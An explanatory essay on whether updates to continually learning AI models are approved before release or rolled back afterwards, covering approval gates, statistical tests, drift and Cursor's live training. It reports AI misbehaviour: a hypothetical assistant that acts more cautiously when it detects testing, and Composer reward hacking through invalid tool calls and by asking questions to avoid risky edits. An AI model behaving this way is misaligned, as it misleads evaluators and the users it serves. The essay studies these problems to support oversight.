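# Pre-approval and rollback for AI models that keep learning after deployment

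## Two ways to handle updates from a model that keeps learning

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. Using the released model does not change its weights. Users' corrections may go into the training data for a later version, but developers freeze and test that version too before releasing it.

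Continual learning breaks this order. It means changing a deployed system's weights or stored knowledge based on what it encounters in use, without retraining it from scratch. Each lasting change is an update. The operator, the company that runs the system, has two basic options. It can hold an update back until a person approves it, or apply the update at once, watch what happens, and restore the earlier version if the update does harm. Requiring approval first delays good updates as well as bad ones, while applying updates at once lets a bad one do damage until someone removes it.

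### Why the tested version stops being the one in service

Safety testing depends on a model's weights staying frozen after release. A government AI safety institute's report on a model's dangerous abilities is useful because users will get the same model that the institute tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, to show what happens when the weights aren't frozen. Before release, evaluators confirm that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change with every suggestion that users accept, reject or correct.

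CodeBot learns more about attack techniques as security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons. Users, many of them honest professionals, push back when it refuses a request, so a model that learns from user satisfaction comes to refuse less. CodeBot may also learn to recognize signs of a test, such as formal questions and systematic probing, and behave more cautiously when it sees them than in ordinary use. None of these changes requires an attack on the system, but after six months the test report describes a version that is no longer in use.

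Another problem is that new training tends to overwrite what a neural network has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that this persists in modern language models. A model's safety training, such as learning to refuse harmful requests, is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so the model can forget that too.

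The Oxford essay uses imagined cases, not measurements, so it leaves open how quickly a test result becomes outdated. It also warns that constant retesting may backfire, because a model that learns from everything it encounters can learn from the tests. An operator can avoid part of this problem by testing a saved copy with learning switched off. Approval first works in a similar way, turning continuous drift back into a series of fixed versions so that someone can examine each one before users get it.

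### What an update can consist of

The Oxford essay keeps the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights. The broader sense also takes in stored text, which an operator may equally need to approve or reverse. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of assistants that improve from their own programming work, describe such a system at round t as

Aₜ = (Sₜ, Hₜ, θₜ)

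where S is the stored material (memories, written procedures known as skills, tools), H is the control code around the model, and θ is the weights. The learning process proposes a changed version. If someone or something accepts the proposal, it becomes Aₜ₊₁; if not, Aₜ stays in place. The proposed version is the candidate and the version now in service is the incumbent.

A stored memory or rule may be a single line of text, such as "run the tests against a local database", which anyone with access can read, correct or delete. A change to the weights is spread over a great many numbers, and no one can reliably identify which ones hold a given lesson. According to the Oxford essay, an operator can delete a harmful document, but removing a harmful pattern from the weights would take something like brain surgery, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

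The operator can return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is a coarse remedy because it discards every change bundled with the bad one, including the good ones. Adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model, ease the problem somewhat. Transformer likens an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. The operator can remove the whole adapter to restore the original model, though the adapter's weights are no easier to read than any others.

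Readability matters for approval as much as for reversal. A reviewer can judge a one-line rule by reading it, but must judge new weights by test results, which cover only the behaviour someone thought to test.

### One update, followed through both arrangements

Suppose a software company uses CodeBot, and its test server has a security certificate that the company made itself. Code that checks the certificate keeps failing there, so several developers delete the check. CodeBot learns from these edits to leave out the certificate check when connecting to company servers. This is sensible on the test server, but on the live payment server it would let an attacker pose as that server and collect the data.

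Zhou and colleagues divide an update into four steps: the system observes something, proposes a change, adopts the change, and reuses it in later work. Days may pass between steps, and the update cannot cause harm until the system reuses it, because a change that is never applied has no effect.

Under approval first, the incumbent keeps running unchanged until the candidate passes a gate, a check required before it takes effect. A gate can be automatic (such as a set of tests), human, or both, and is called a sign-off when a person makes the final decision. The reviewer reaches this candidate at noon on day 3. If she sees that the lesson applies too broadly, she rejects the candidate and it does no harm. If she misses the problem, the update takes effect and can do the same harm it would have done on day 1, only later.

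Now suppose the operator applies the update at once. At nine the next morning, CodeBot writes payment code without the check and a developer accepts it. Nobody notices until a security scan flags the code at three in the afternoon on day 4. The operator takes two hours to trace the fault to the update and decide what to do. The rollback, which means putting an earlier version back into service after a later one has been live, takes one more hour.

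| Moment | Approval first, reviewer refuses | Approval first, reviewer accepts | Applied at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Day 1, 12:00 | Day 1, 12:00 | Day 1, 12:00 |
| Approval decision | Day 3, 12:00 | Day 3, 12:00 | None |
| Taking effect | Never | Day 3, 12:00 | Day 1, 12:00 |
| First harm | None | Day 4, 09:00 | Day 2, 09:00 |
| Detection | None needed | Day 6, 15:00 | Day 4, 15:00 |
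| Reversal complete | None needed | Day 6, 18:00 | Day 4, 18:00 |

The time to reversal, T, runs from when an update takes effect to when it is fully removed. In both cases where the update goes live, T is 78 hours, 75 of which pass before the problem is noticed. A faster rollback mechanism would have saved at most an hour. The table also shows why an operator who requires approval still needs to be able to roll back updates. A reviewer who sometimes errs will approve some bad updates, and those will take just as long to detect.

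Rollback restores the assistant but does not repair the payment code that developers accepted in the meantime. The lasting harm (I) is that this code stays in the company's files without its certificate check until someone finds and fixes it.

Suppose instead that the lesson had been a good one, for example that the company had moved to a newer version of a software library. Immediate application would then have given the developers two more days of correct suggestions. The operator does not know in advance which story a candidate will follow, so a comparison of the two arrangements has to work with averages over many candidates:

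- π is the share of candidates that are beneficial.
- α is the chance that the gate accepts a beneficial candidate, and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one.
- G is the average gain from a beneficial update and L the average loss from a harmful one, both counted for updates that take effect at once.

If 90 of 100 candidates are beneficial, and the reviewer accepts 81 of those 90 and 2 of the 10 harmful ones, then π is 0.9, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2. G and L can be in any common unit, such as hours of developers' work saved and lost. A harmful update can be subtle. Often it is a regression, a loss of performance or safety compared with the earlier version, and sometimes an improvement elsewhere helps to hide the loss.

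An operator can also combine the two arrangements, for instance by giving a new version to a small share of users first, which is called canary release.

### Both arrangements already exist for stored memories

Two command-line coding assistants illustrate the contrast. Zhou and colleagues report that Google's Gemini CLI applies the memories it extracts from past sessions only after approval, while Anthropic's Claude Code writes memories that users can inspect and edit. Google's and Anthropic's documentation supports these descriptions, with some qualifications.

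Google's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature that is off by default. Once a user turns it on, a background process looks through past sessions that contain at least ten user messages and have been idle for at least three hours. It drafts reusable skills and changes to the memory files, then puts them in an inbox for the user to read and apply or discard. The process cannot edit the active memory files itself. Some of the delay therefore comes before review, while the process waits for a session to have been idle long enough. By design, the assistant can skip this review and write directly to a memory file when a user explicitly tells it to remember something.

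The approval-first example, Auto Memory, is an optional, experimental feature of Gemini CLI, which Google has withdrawn from most individual users. *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) announced that Google would end the service for free users and consumer subscribers on 18 June 2026 and keep it for enterprise licences and paid API keys. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that the consumer shutdown took effect. The successor, Antigravity CLI, launched without some of Gemini CLI's features, and Auto Memory is not among those the announcement lists as carried over.

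Claude Code has the opposite default. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, its automatic memory is on unless the user turns it off. During a session, the assistant writes notes about things like build commands, debugging insights and the user's preferences. At the start of each later session, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever comes first. The notes are plain text that the user can edit or delete at any time. A message appears when the assistant writes a memory, so the user can check it immediately. Otherwise, a wrong note stays until the user opens the folder or notices the assistant repeating a mistake.

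Other products check at a different stage. According to the survey, GitHub Copilot compares a remembered fact with the current code before using it. Prime Intellect's Prime Agent keeps a history of its revisions so that a user can return to an earlier one.

These examples show that both arrangements are practical for text, but they are weaker evidence about weights. A bad note in Claude Code affects one project on one machine, and the person it harms can usually delete it. A bad change to the weights may affect everyone who uses the product, and users can't delete it as they would a line of text.

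### How far weight updates have reached products

Companies still mostly release leading general-purpose models as fixed versions. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for such models, and Transformer likewise described their weights as frozen after release. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking up saved text. Zhou and colleagues list 14 coding tools documented as of September 2026. None publicly offers lasting weight changes that come from work on a particular customer's code, but 13 keep some form of stored memory, skills or context.

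That finding does not cover training on data pooled from many users, which the survey treats as part of the provider's release cycle. In that kind of training, the gap between use and training has already shrunk considerably. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on live user interactions and says it produces a new checkpoint every five hours. Each checkpoint is still a distinct version that the company could test or restore, so this is a very fast release cycle rather than a model that changes mid-conversation. Radical Ventures says that the "self-evolving models" of the company Writer periodically incorporate short-term insights into their weights, but Radical is an investor in Writer, so its description needs independent support.

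Research has meanwhile moved towards models that alter themselves. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a preprint, posted on 16 November, in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors let an openly available model with 27 billion weights edit those weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it. In one set of eight reported sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

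Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment did not show that gains accumulate across sessions. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The newspaper found no independent replication. The researchers ask that a person approve every model made this way.

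## How an approval gate decides

Requiring a person's approval does not specify what that person should review or how good the evidence must be. An approval gate has six steps: the operator keeps the candidate version separate from the live service, compares it with the current version, gathers the evidence, decides whether to approve the update, records the decision and, if the update is approved, activates it.

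### From candidate to live version

The operator first runs the candidate as a separate copy, so that users don't see its answers and its actions don't affect real files. CodeBot, for example, could run on a test machine with copies of the company's programs. The operator keeps learning switched off in the copy so that it releases the same version it tested.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic gate for a system that repairs faulty programs. The system's weights never change. Instead, it learns a skill, which here is an instruction of exactly 360 characters that goes into the prompt. When an editing model proposes a new skill, the gate runs the old and new skills on the same repair tasks. It checks the repaired programs against public examples, private tests that the models never see, and rules about how outputs should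 relate to one another, such as that sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once.

Both versions must be tested on the same tasks, because a candidate given an easier batch would look better than it is. Even on the same tasks, a small difference can be luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) examined the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score. One model kept proposing changes to the instructions given to small language models, and each change was scored on the same small set of problems (40 in the main maths test). When no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of the accepted changes brought no gain on fresh problems, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

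ZayxShawn's alternative treats the comparison as a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and ignores problems that both versions get right or both get wrong. On the remaining problems, each win for the candidate multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each loss halves it. The gate accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20. A candidate no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, however long the test runs. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one early loss, the candidate needs ten wins.

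In runs with one real improvement among useless changes, this gate accepted only the improvement. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well in those runs. ZayxShawn ran each setting only five times, on models with at most 3 billion weights, so the perfect record may not hold elsewhere.

A candidate can also improve at its intended task but get worse at others, so the gate that Cheng and colleagues built reruns tasks from every earlier round. For each batch and each kind of test, it computes a lower bound on the candidate's gain, a cautious estimate that allows for luck in the choice of tasks. This bound must be above zero on the private tests for the current kind of task and no worse than minus 2 percentage points everywhere else, so a large gain in one place can't make up for a loss in another.

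The batches are small, though, some with only four tasks. A fault that affects one task in twenty has about an 81% chance of not showing up in a batch that size. If the two versions score the same on all four, the lower bound is zero and the candidate passes.

A gate that compares only the highest risk score across several categories can miss increases in the others. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes such a gate for personal assistants, which also has a veto for severe cases and a check on usefulness. If an update lowers the worst category from 8% to 7% but raises another from 1% to 6%, the highest score has fallen, so the update counts as an improvement in this comparison.

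The record should show which versions the operator compared, on which tests, with what results, and who made the decision. If something goes wrong later, the operator can then see what the tests covered and which update to suspect. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the case, the measure and the improvement that justified each accepted change.

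Before activating the candidate, the operator saves the incumbent for a possible rollback. The operator also needs to check that the incumbent is still the version used in the comparison. If another update went live during the review, the candidate was compared with a model that is no longer in use, and at least some of the tests need repeating.

### What a human decision adds

A human reviewer can look for problems that nobody anticipated when writing the automatic tests. CodeBot's lesson about certificates would pass any test on the company's test server, because code that skips the certificate check works there. A reviewer who reads the lesson can ask whether it also applies to the payment server. She can order another test, weigh a small gain in speed against a small loss in security, or reject a candidate that looks wrong in a way the scores don't measure.

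When an update consists of new weights, the reviewer can't read the changes, so her judgement adds most if she tries out the candidate model herself instead of relying on a summary of the test results.

Review takes time, and a reviewer in a hurry tries fewer cases and trusts the summary more, so more harmful candidates get through and β goes up. If she approves whatever passed the automatic tests, her sign-off adds delay but no protection. Managers can also overrule their testers' doubts, as OpenAI did when it launched an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

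### When a gate does more good than harm

Cheng and colleagues give a simple condition for judging whether a gate's mistakes are tolerable. Of all candidates, a share πα are beneficial and accepted, for an average gain of G. A share (1 − π)β are harmful and accepted, at an average loss of L. A rejected candidate contributes nothing because the incumbent stays in place. The expected change per candidate is

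παG − (1 − π)βL

and updating through the gate does net good when

παG > (1 − π)βL

The reviewer from the earlier example has π = 0.9, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2. Suppose a beneficial update saves developers 10 hours on average and a harmful one loses them 200.

| Arrangement | α | β | Expected gain (hours) | Expected loss (hours) | Net per candidate (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 20.0 | −11.0 |
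| Careful reviewer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 4.0 | +4.1 |
| Hurried reviewer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.1 | 10.0 | −1.9 |

With the hurried reviewer, the company loses less than it would with no gate, but it would do better by never updating. The break-even point is β = 0.405.

The quality of the candidates matters as much as the quality of the review. Rearranging the condition gives

α/β > (1 − π)L / (πG)

The right-hand side is about 2.2 in this example, and the careful reviewer's ratio is 4.5. If only half of the candidates were beneficial, the right-hand side would be 20. To exceed that, a reviewer who accepts 90% of the good candidates would have to accept fewer than 4.5% of the bad ones.

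Making a gate stricter usually lowers α along with β. In one of ZayxShawn's tests, where a real improvement of about 18 percentage points was available, the betting gate captured 14 points and accepted no useless changes. Keeping every change that scored higher captured all 18 points, but 17% of the accepted changes were harmful.

The condition compares updating through a gate with never updating. It leaves out the benefit lost while a good update waits for approval, and it doesn't determine whether approving updates first is better than applying them and rolling back the bad ones.

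### Testing that a candidate is not much worse

Most updates aim to improve one measure, and an operator who required proof of improvement on every measure would reject nearly all of them. So for the other measures, operators usually just require evidence that the update isn't worse by more than a set amount. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test, and they call the permitted loss the margin.

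Let d be the candidate's true score minus the incumbent's, and m the margin. A superiority test requires the lower confidence bound on d to be above 0, while a non-inferiority test requires it to be above −m. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the candidate scores 0.5 points lower than the incumbent. With an uncertainty of ±1 point, the lower bound is −1.5 and the candidate passes the non-inferiority test. With an uncertainty of ±3 points, the lower bound is −3.5 and it fails, because there is too little data to rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

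Drug regulators have firm guidance on choosing the margin. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014), they calculate two possible margins and use the narrower. One typically preserves at least half of the standard drug's known effect, and the other is the difference doctors would find clinically acceptable.

A non-inferiority result means little unless the reference is good. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (2025) points out that comparing two unproven treatments typically does little to advance knowledge. The test must also be able to detect a difference. *Through the looking glass* (2011) explains that insensitivity will probably make a superiority trial fail to show a benefit, but may make a non-inferiority trial succeed. An AI operator faces the same problem with an easy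 test set, because if every version scores 100%, every candidate looks non-inferior.

### How small losses add up

A non-inferiority test limits the damage from one update. It doesn't limit the damage from a series of updates if each one faces only the version just before it. Suppose a gate allows a loss of up to 2%, and ten updates in a row each make the model 1% worse. All ten are within the margin, but the final model performs at

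0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

of the original level, a loss of 9.6%. A model that once solved 90% of its tasks now solves about 81%. If each update had used the full 2%, the total loss would have been about 18%.

The drug literature calls this bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress* (2026) describes how it happens with migraine drugs. One trial shows that drug B is non-inferior to drug A, another shows that drug C is non-inferior to drug B, and nobody checks how much of drug A's benefit is left. The article recommends tying the margin partly to the original drug's results against a placebo. In the ten-update example, comparing every candidate with the original model would stop the third update, because the total loss by that point would be almost 3%.

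Poorly run trials make bio-creep more likely. When patients switch to the other treatment, the two groups look more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020) reports that if 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

### Which earlier version to compare with

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting makers of AI medical software update their products under rules agreed in advance, but it left the details of those rules open. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, tested several possible rules on simulated programs that classify patients as ill or healthy. The paper first appeared in December 2019 and was published in the journal *Biometrics* in September 2020, so it predates today's language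 models.

They measured each version by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 percentage points on either measure and improved at least one. The four main policies were:

- Baseline compares each candidate with the original version.
- Reset compares each candidate with the version now in service.
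- BAC, for "bad approval count", compares each candidate with every version approved so far. It also rations the risk of error, so that the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive steps is at most 0.2.
- BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes similar comparisons but allows more testing after a version has proved better than the previous benchmark.

The table shows sensitivity in three of the simulations, along with two extreme policies for comparison. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

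| Policy | Candidates steadily decline: final version | Candidates improve and decline in turn: final version | Candidates learn from growing data: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

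In the steady decline, each candidate lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from one candidate to the next. Reset approved about nine of these updates and ended with a model that was clearly worse on both measures. Baseline prevented most of the damage because it compared candidates with the original version, which stayed fixed.

Baseline did badly when the candidates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better. It approved about 42 updates, including many that lost earlier gains, because a model could lose much of its improvement and still compare well with the original. Comparing with the original therefore protects the starting level but not recent gains, which are protected by comparing with the current version. BAC and BABR protect both by comparing candidates with the original, the current version and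 the approved versions in between.

The extra protection delayed improvements. When the candidates learned from growing data, average sensitivity was 0.825 under BAC, compared with 0.922 when every candidate was approved. The final versions were almost equally good, so most of the gap came from the delay.

BAC also depends on conditions staying fairly stable. In another simulation, the candidates were worse on average but looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of them, and its average sensitivity was 0.687, compared with 0.712 without updates. Feng and colleagues concluded that an automatic policy can't limit errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of benefit. They suggested a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

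### What followed the 2019 paper

The FDA has since turned its proposal into formal guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can update its software without submitting a new marketing application for each change the plan covers.

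Good test data is scarce, so developers reuse it. They learn something about the test set from each approval or rejection, and later modifications may come to fit that set instead of the real world. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who submits 50 modifications, all worse than the original model, for testing on the same 100 cases. Testing each one separately at the 10% error level led to at least one wrong approval in 75% of runs. By the end, the test set score on a standard accuracy measure had risen, although true performance had fallen.

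The proposed remedy is to tell the developer only whether the candidate passed, and to divide a fixed allowance for error among all the tests. Some of the allowance becomes available again after each approval. This kept the chance of any wrong approval at 10%. In a second simulation, with mostly good candidates, the best version of the method approved 5.5 updates on average, while the standard correction for repeated testing approved two.

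A model that keeps learning may produce candidates indefinitely, so the operator can't divide the allowance for wrong approvals by a known number of tests. ZayxShawn's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 1,000 useless candidates could produce up to 50 wrong approvals. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes giving each successive edit a smaller share of one overall allowance. The individual statistical tools are well established, but the paper doesn't prove that combining them is safe for a system that proposes its own edits.

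### How often a fix breaks something else

The Self-Healing Harness gives a rough idea of how often AI systems propose harmful updates to themselves. Tayebati and colleagues studied AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. When an agent did badly, it wrote itself a new rule as text that it could look up later. The model's weights never changed.

Where possible, the gate tested a rule by replaying old sessions with the rule in place. It used up to three sessions containing the failure that prompted the rule and up to two "protected" sessions, in which the agent had done at least some things well. The rule had to raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions without lowering any measure by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

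Across 16 runs with four models and three sets of tasks, the agents proposed 2,306 rules. The gate rejected 1,062 of them, or about 46%. Replay decided 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these (55%), the rule had fixed the original failure but damaged protected behaviour. In the other 172, it hadn't fixed the failure.

The gate also accepted 420 rules after replay. In total, 631 rules fixed the failure that prompted them, but a third of those did measurable damage elsewhere. A gate that checked only whether a rule fixed that failure would have accepted all 631.

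The true rate of damage could be higher or lower than measured. Two protected sessions cover very little of what an agent does, so the gate must have missed some harm. But agents behave a little differently each time, and Tayebati and colleagues didn't repeat the replays to see whether the verdicts stayed the same, so some of the 211 may be due to chance.

When replay wasn't possible, the gate let the agent use the rule in its next three sessions and checked whether the original failure became less common. This trial included no protected sessions. On Terminal-Bench, one of the three sets of tasks, the gate used only this trial and rejected no rules.

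Agents with the harness scored higher than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would produce. The study didn't include a test in which the same rules were accepted without a gate, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rejecting bad rules.

In one run, rules that had each passed the gate seem to have done harm together. The agent led the version without the harness by 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks but trailed it by 0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted one another, or there may have been too many for the agent to use well. The harness also replayed stored sessions with all active rules in place, but this check was meant to detect large drops in those sessions, not a slight decline across new tasks.

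### Limiting changes to the weights

An operator can apply a change to the weights at partial strength, unlike a text rule, which is either in force or not. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) uses this to limit how much a model forgets. Each update is an adapter that the operator merges into the model. Before the merge, the gate measures forgetting. If it is within a set budget, the gate accepts the full update. If not, the gate searches for the largest number between 0.1 and 1 by which it can multiply the adapter's weights and keep forgetting within the budget. If no value works, it rejects the update.

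Hoy and Celik tried three ways of measuring forgetting. The first is the drop in correct answers to questions about earlier updates. The second is the model's loss of confidence in its own answers, measured in bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word). The third is KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token have changed.

The researchers tested these gates on Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. In each of 12 runs, the model learned from eight items in turn. The researchers then compared its accuracy on questions about those items with the original model's.

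| Measure of forgetting | Budget | Summed change over eight items | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in correct answers | 7% | +0.397 | +5.0 |
| Drop in correct answers | 10% | +0.330 | +4.1 |
| Loss of confidence | 0.08 bits | +0.216 | +2.7 |
| Loss of confidence | 0.06 bits | +0.147 | +1.8 |
| KL divergence | 0.7 bits | +0.154 | +1.9 |
| KL divergence | 0.5 bits | −0.201 | −2.5 |

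The paper's headline gain of 40% is the sum of the gains on the eight items, which averaged 5 points. The main text gives only the better of two evaluations for each measure. The worst gate left the model less accurate than it had been before learning anything. Scores for single items were uncertain by roughly 5 to 10 points, so the ranking of the gates could change in a larger experiment. The experiment had no run without a gate, so it is unknown how much forgetting the gates prevented.

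The best and worst gates allowed about the same total KL divergence from the original model (1.39 and 1.46 bits), so limiting how far a model changes doesn't ensure that it changes for the better.

### What a gate can miss

A gate binds only the updates that pass through it. Even then, it can catch only the kinds of harm that its tests measure.

Cheng and colleagues showed that an approved skill can help or hurt depending on which tasks the system uses it for. Their gate had tested a skill on one kind of repair task and accepted it for that kind. When the system used the skill for every kind of task, its average score on hidden tests was 0.713, lower than the 0.775 it would have scored by learning nothing. With the same skill and the same gate decision, the score rose to 0.816 when the system used the skill only for the kind of task it came from.

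In 27 further runs with the tasks in random order, using skills everywhere did less damage, scoring only about 0.008 below learning nothing. Restricting each skill to its own kind of task still gave the best results of the three. For CodeBot, the equivalent would be to approve the certificate lesson only for the test server. That is easy for a text rule that the system looks up when needed, but much harder for a change merged into weights that every task uses.

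Adding more tests helps if they catch errors that the existing ones miss. The harness tests measured how well agents did their tasks, so a rule that made an agent faster but more careless with private data could have passed. Tayebati and colleagues note that an operator could add safety scores to the same gate, but someone would first have to decide which safety failures to look for.

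## What waiting for approval costs

An approval process that rarely makes mistakes can still do more harm than good, because reviews take time and the current model stays in use until they end.

### Four costs of waiting

Waiting for approval delays good updates, so some of their benefit is lost. Suppose CodeBot's lesson about the newer software library would save developers 10 hours of work, spread evenly over the 20 days before the company changes the library again. A two-day wait for approval loses one of those hours. In general, a delay of D loses a fraction D/U of the benefit, where U is how long the improvement stays useful. Later versions of a model normally keep what earlier ones learned, so U can be much longer than the life of any single version.

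When the reviewer wrongly refuses a good update, its whole benefit is lost unless a later candidate includes the same lesson. The average loss per candidate is π(1 − α)G, which is 0.9 hours for the careful reviewer, with π and α both at 0.9 and G at 10 hours.

The reviewer's hours count too. The careful reviewer left the company 4.1 hours better off per candidate, after allowing for her wrong refusals, but late arrival takes away 0.8 of those hours. If each review also takes 4 hours, the company ends up 0.7 hours worse off per candidate than if it had never updated. With 100 times as many developers, the gain and the loss from lateness would both be 100 times larger, but the review would still take 4 hours. Reviewers' time therefore matters more than lateness only in small deployments.

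Waiting for approval also delays repairs. If the company finds that CodeBot is leaving out certificate checks and trains a corrected version, a two-day review lets the faulty version produce unsafe code for two more days. Rollback can help in the meantime if an earlier version lacks the fault, but not against a newly discovered weakness that every version shares. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on how organisations deliver software, recommends making the ordinary approval process fast and reliable enough to handle emergency changes as well.

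### How Cursor turns live use into updates

Cursor has built its training around short delays. Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a lot of evidence about which suggestions people accept.

The method is reinforcement learning (RL). The training program gives each action a score, called the reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

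0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is lower. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

To find out how to change the weights, the training program estimates

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log q(a | s, θ)]

Here J(θ) is the average reward of a model with weights θ, and ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. R(s, a) is the reward for suggestion a when the user's code is in state s, and q is the probability that the model makes that suggestion. E is the average over suggestions made by the model with exactly those weights. Once the weights change, the stored suggestions come from a different model. If the new version proposes a kind of edit that the old one never did, we can't tell from the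 old records whether users would accept it.

Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to get data for the next training step. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want.

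*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for the user. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding sessions, which reproduce a computer well but a human user badly. Live training takes place in sessions with real users, so it doesn't need to simulate them.

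Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns users' responses into rewards, and the training program adjusts all the weights. Cursor then runs automatic tests, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions, and deploys the checkpoint if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. The post describes no step in which a person approves each checkpoint.

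Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different groups of users different versions of Composer 1.5. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor's post also omits the number of checkpoints between the versions compared, so readers can't estimate how much improvement users would miss during a five-hour delay.

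If Cursor had to wait for approval, it could either pause training during the review, which would lengthen every cycle, or keep training on data from the older version of the model. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make training harder and to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps users. They don't report testing how much delay the method can tolerate.

Live training is also only part of how Composer improves. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in environments that imitate Cursor sessions, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* attributes that version's gains to larger-scale training, more complex environments and new learning methods. Named releases such as Composer 2.5 come out months apart, so a few days of review would delay them little.

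In August 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* still described releasing an improved checkpoint several times a day. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company that month, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor's editor became Grok Build on 30 November. It is unclear whether live training has continued under the new name.

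### Two faults in Composer's reward

Composer twice learned to raise its reward without helping users, a problem known as reward hacking. One case involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Failed tasks normally earned a negative reward, but Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples earned none. Training therefore favoured invalid calls on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative examples.

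In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. Bad edits lowered the reward but clarifying questions didn't, so Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward counteracted the shift away from editing, so the rate of editing would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

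Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such faults easier to catch than simulation, because real users notice when the model stops helping, and each attempted exploit becomes a kind of bug report. But by then those users have already had worse help. The post doesn't give the number of users affected or how long each fault lasted.

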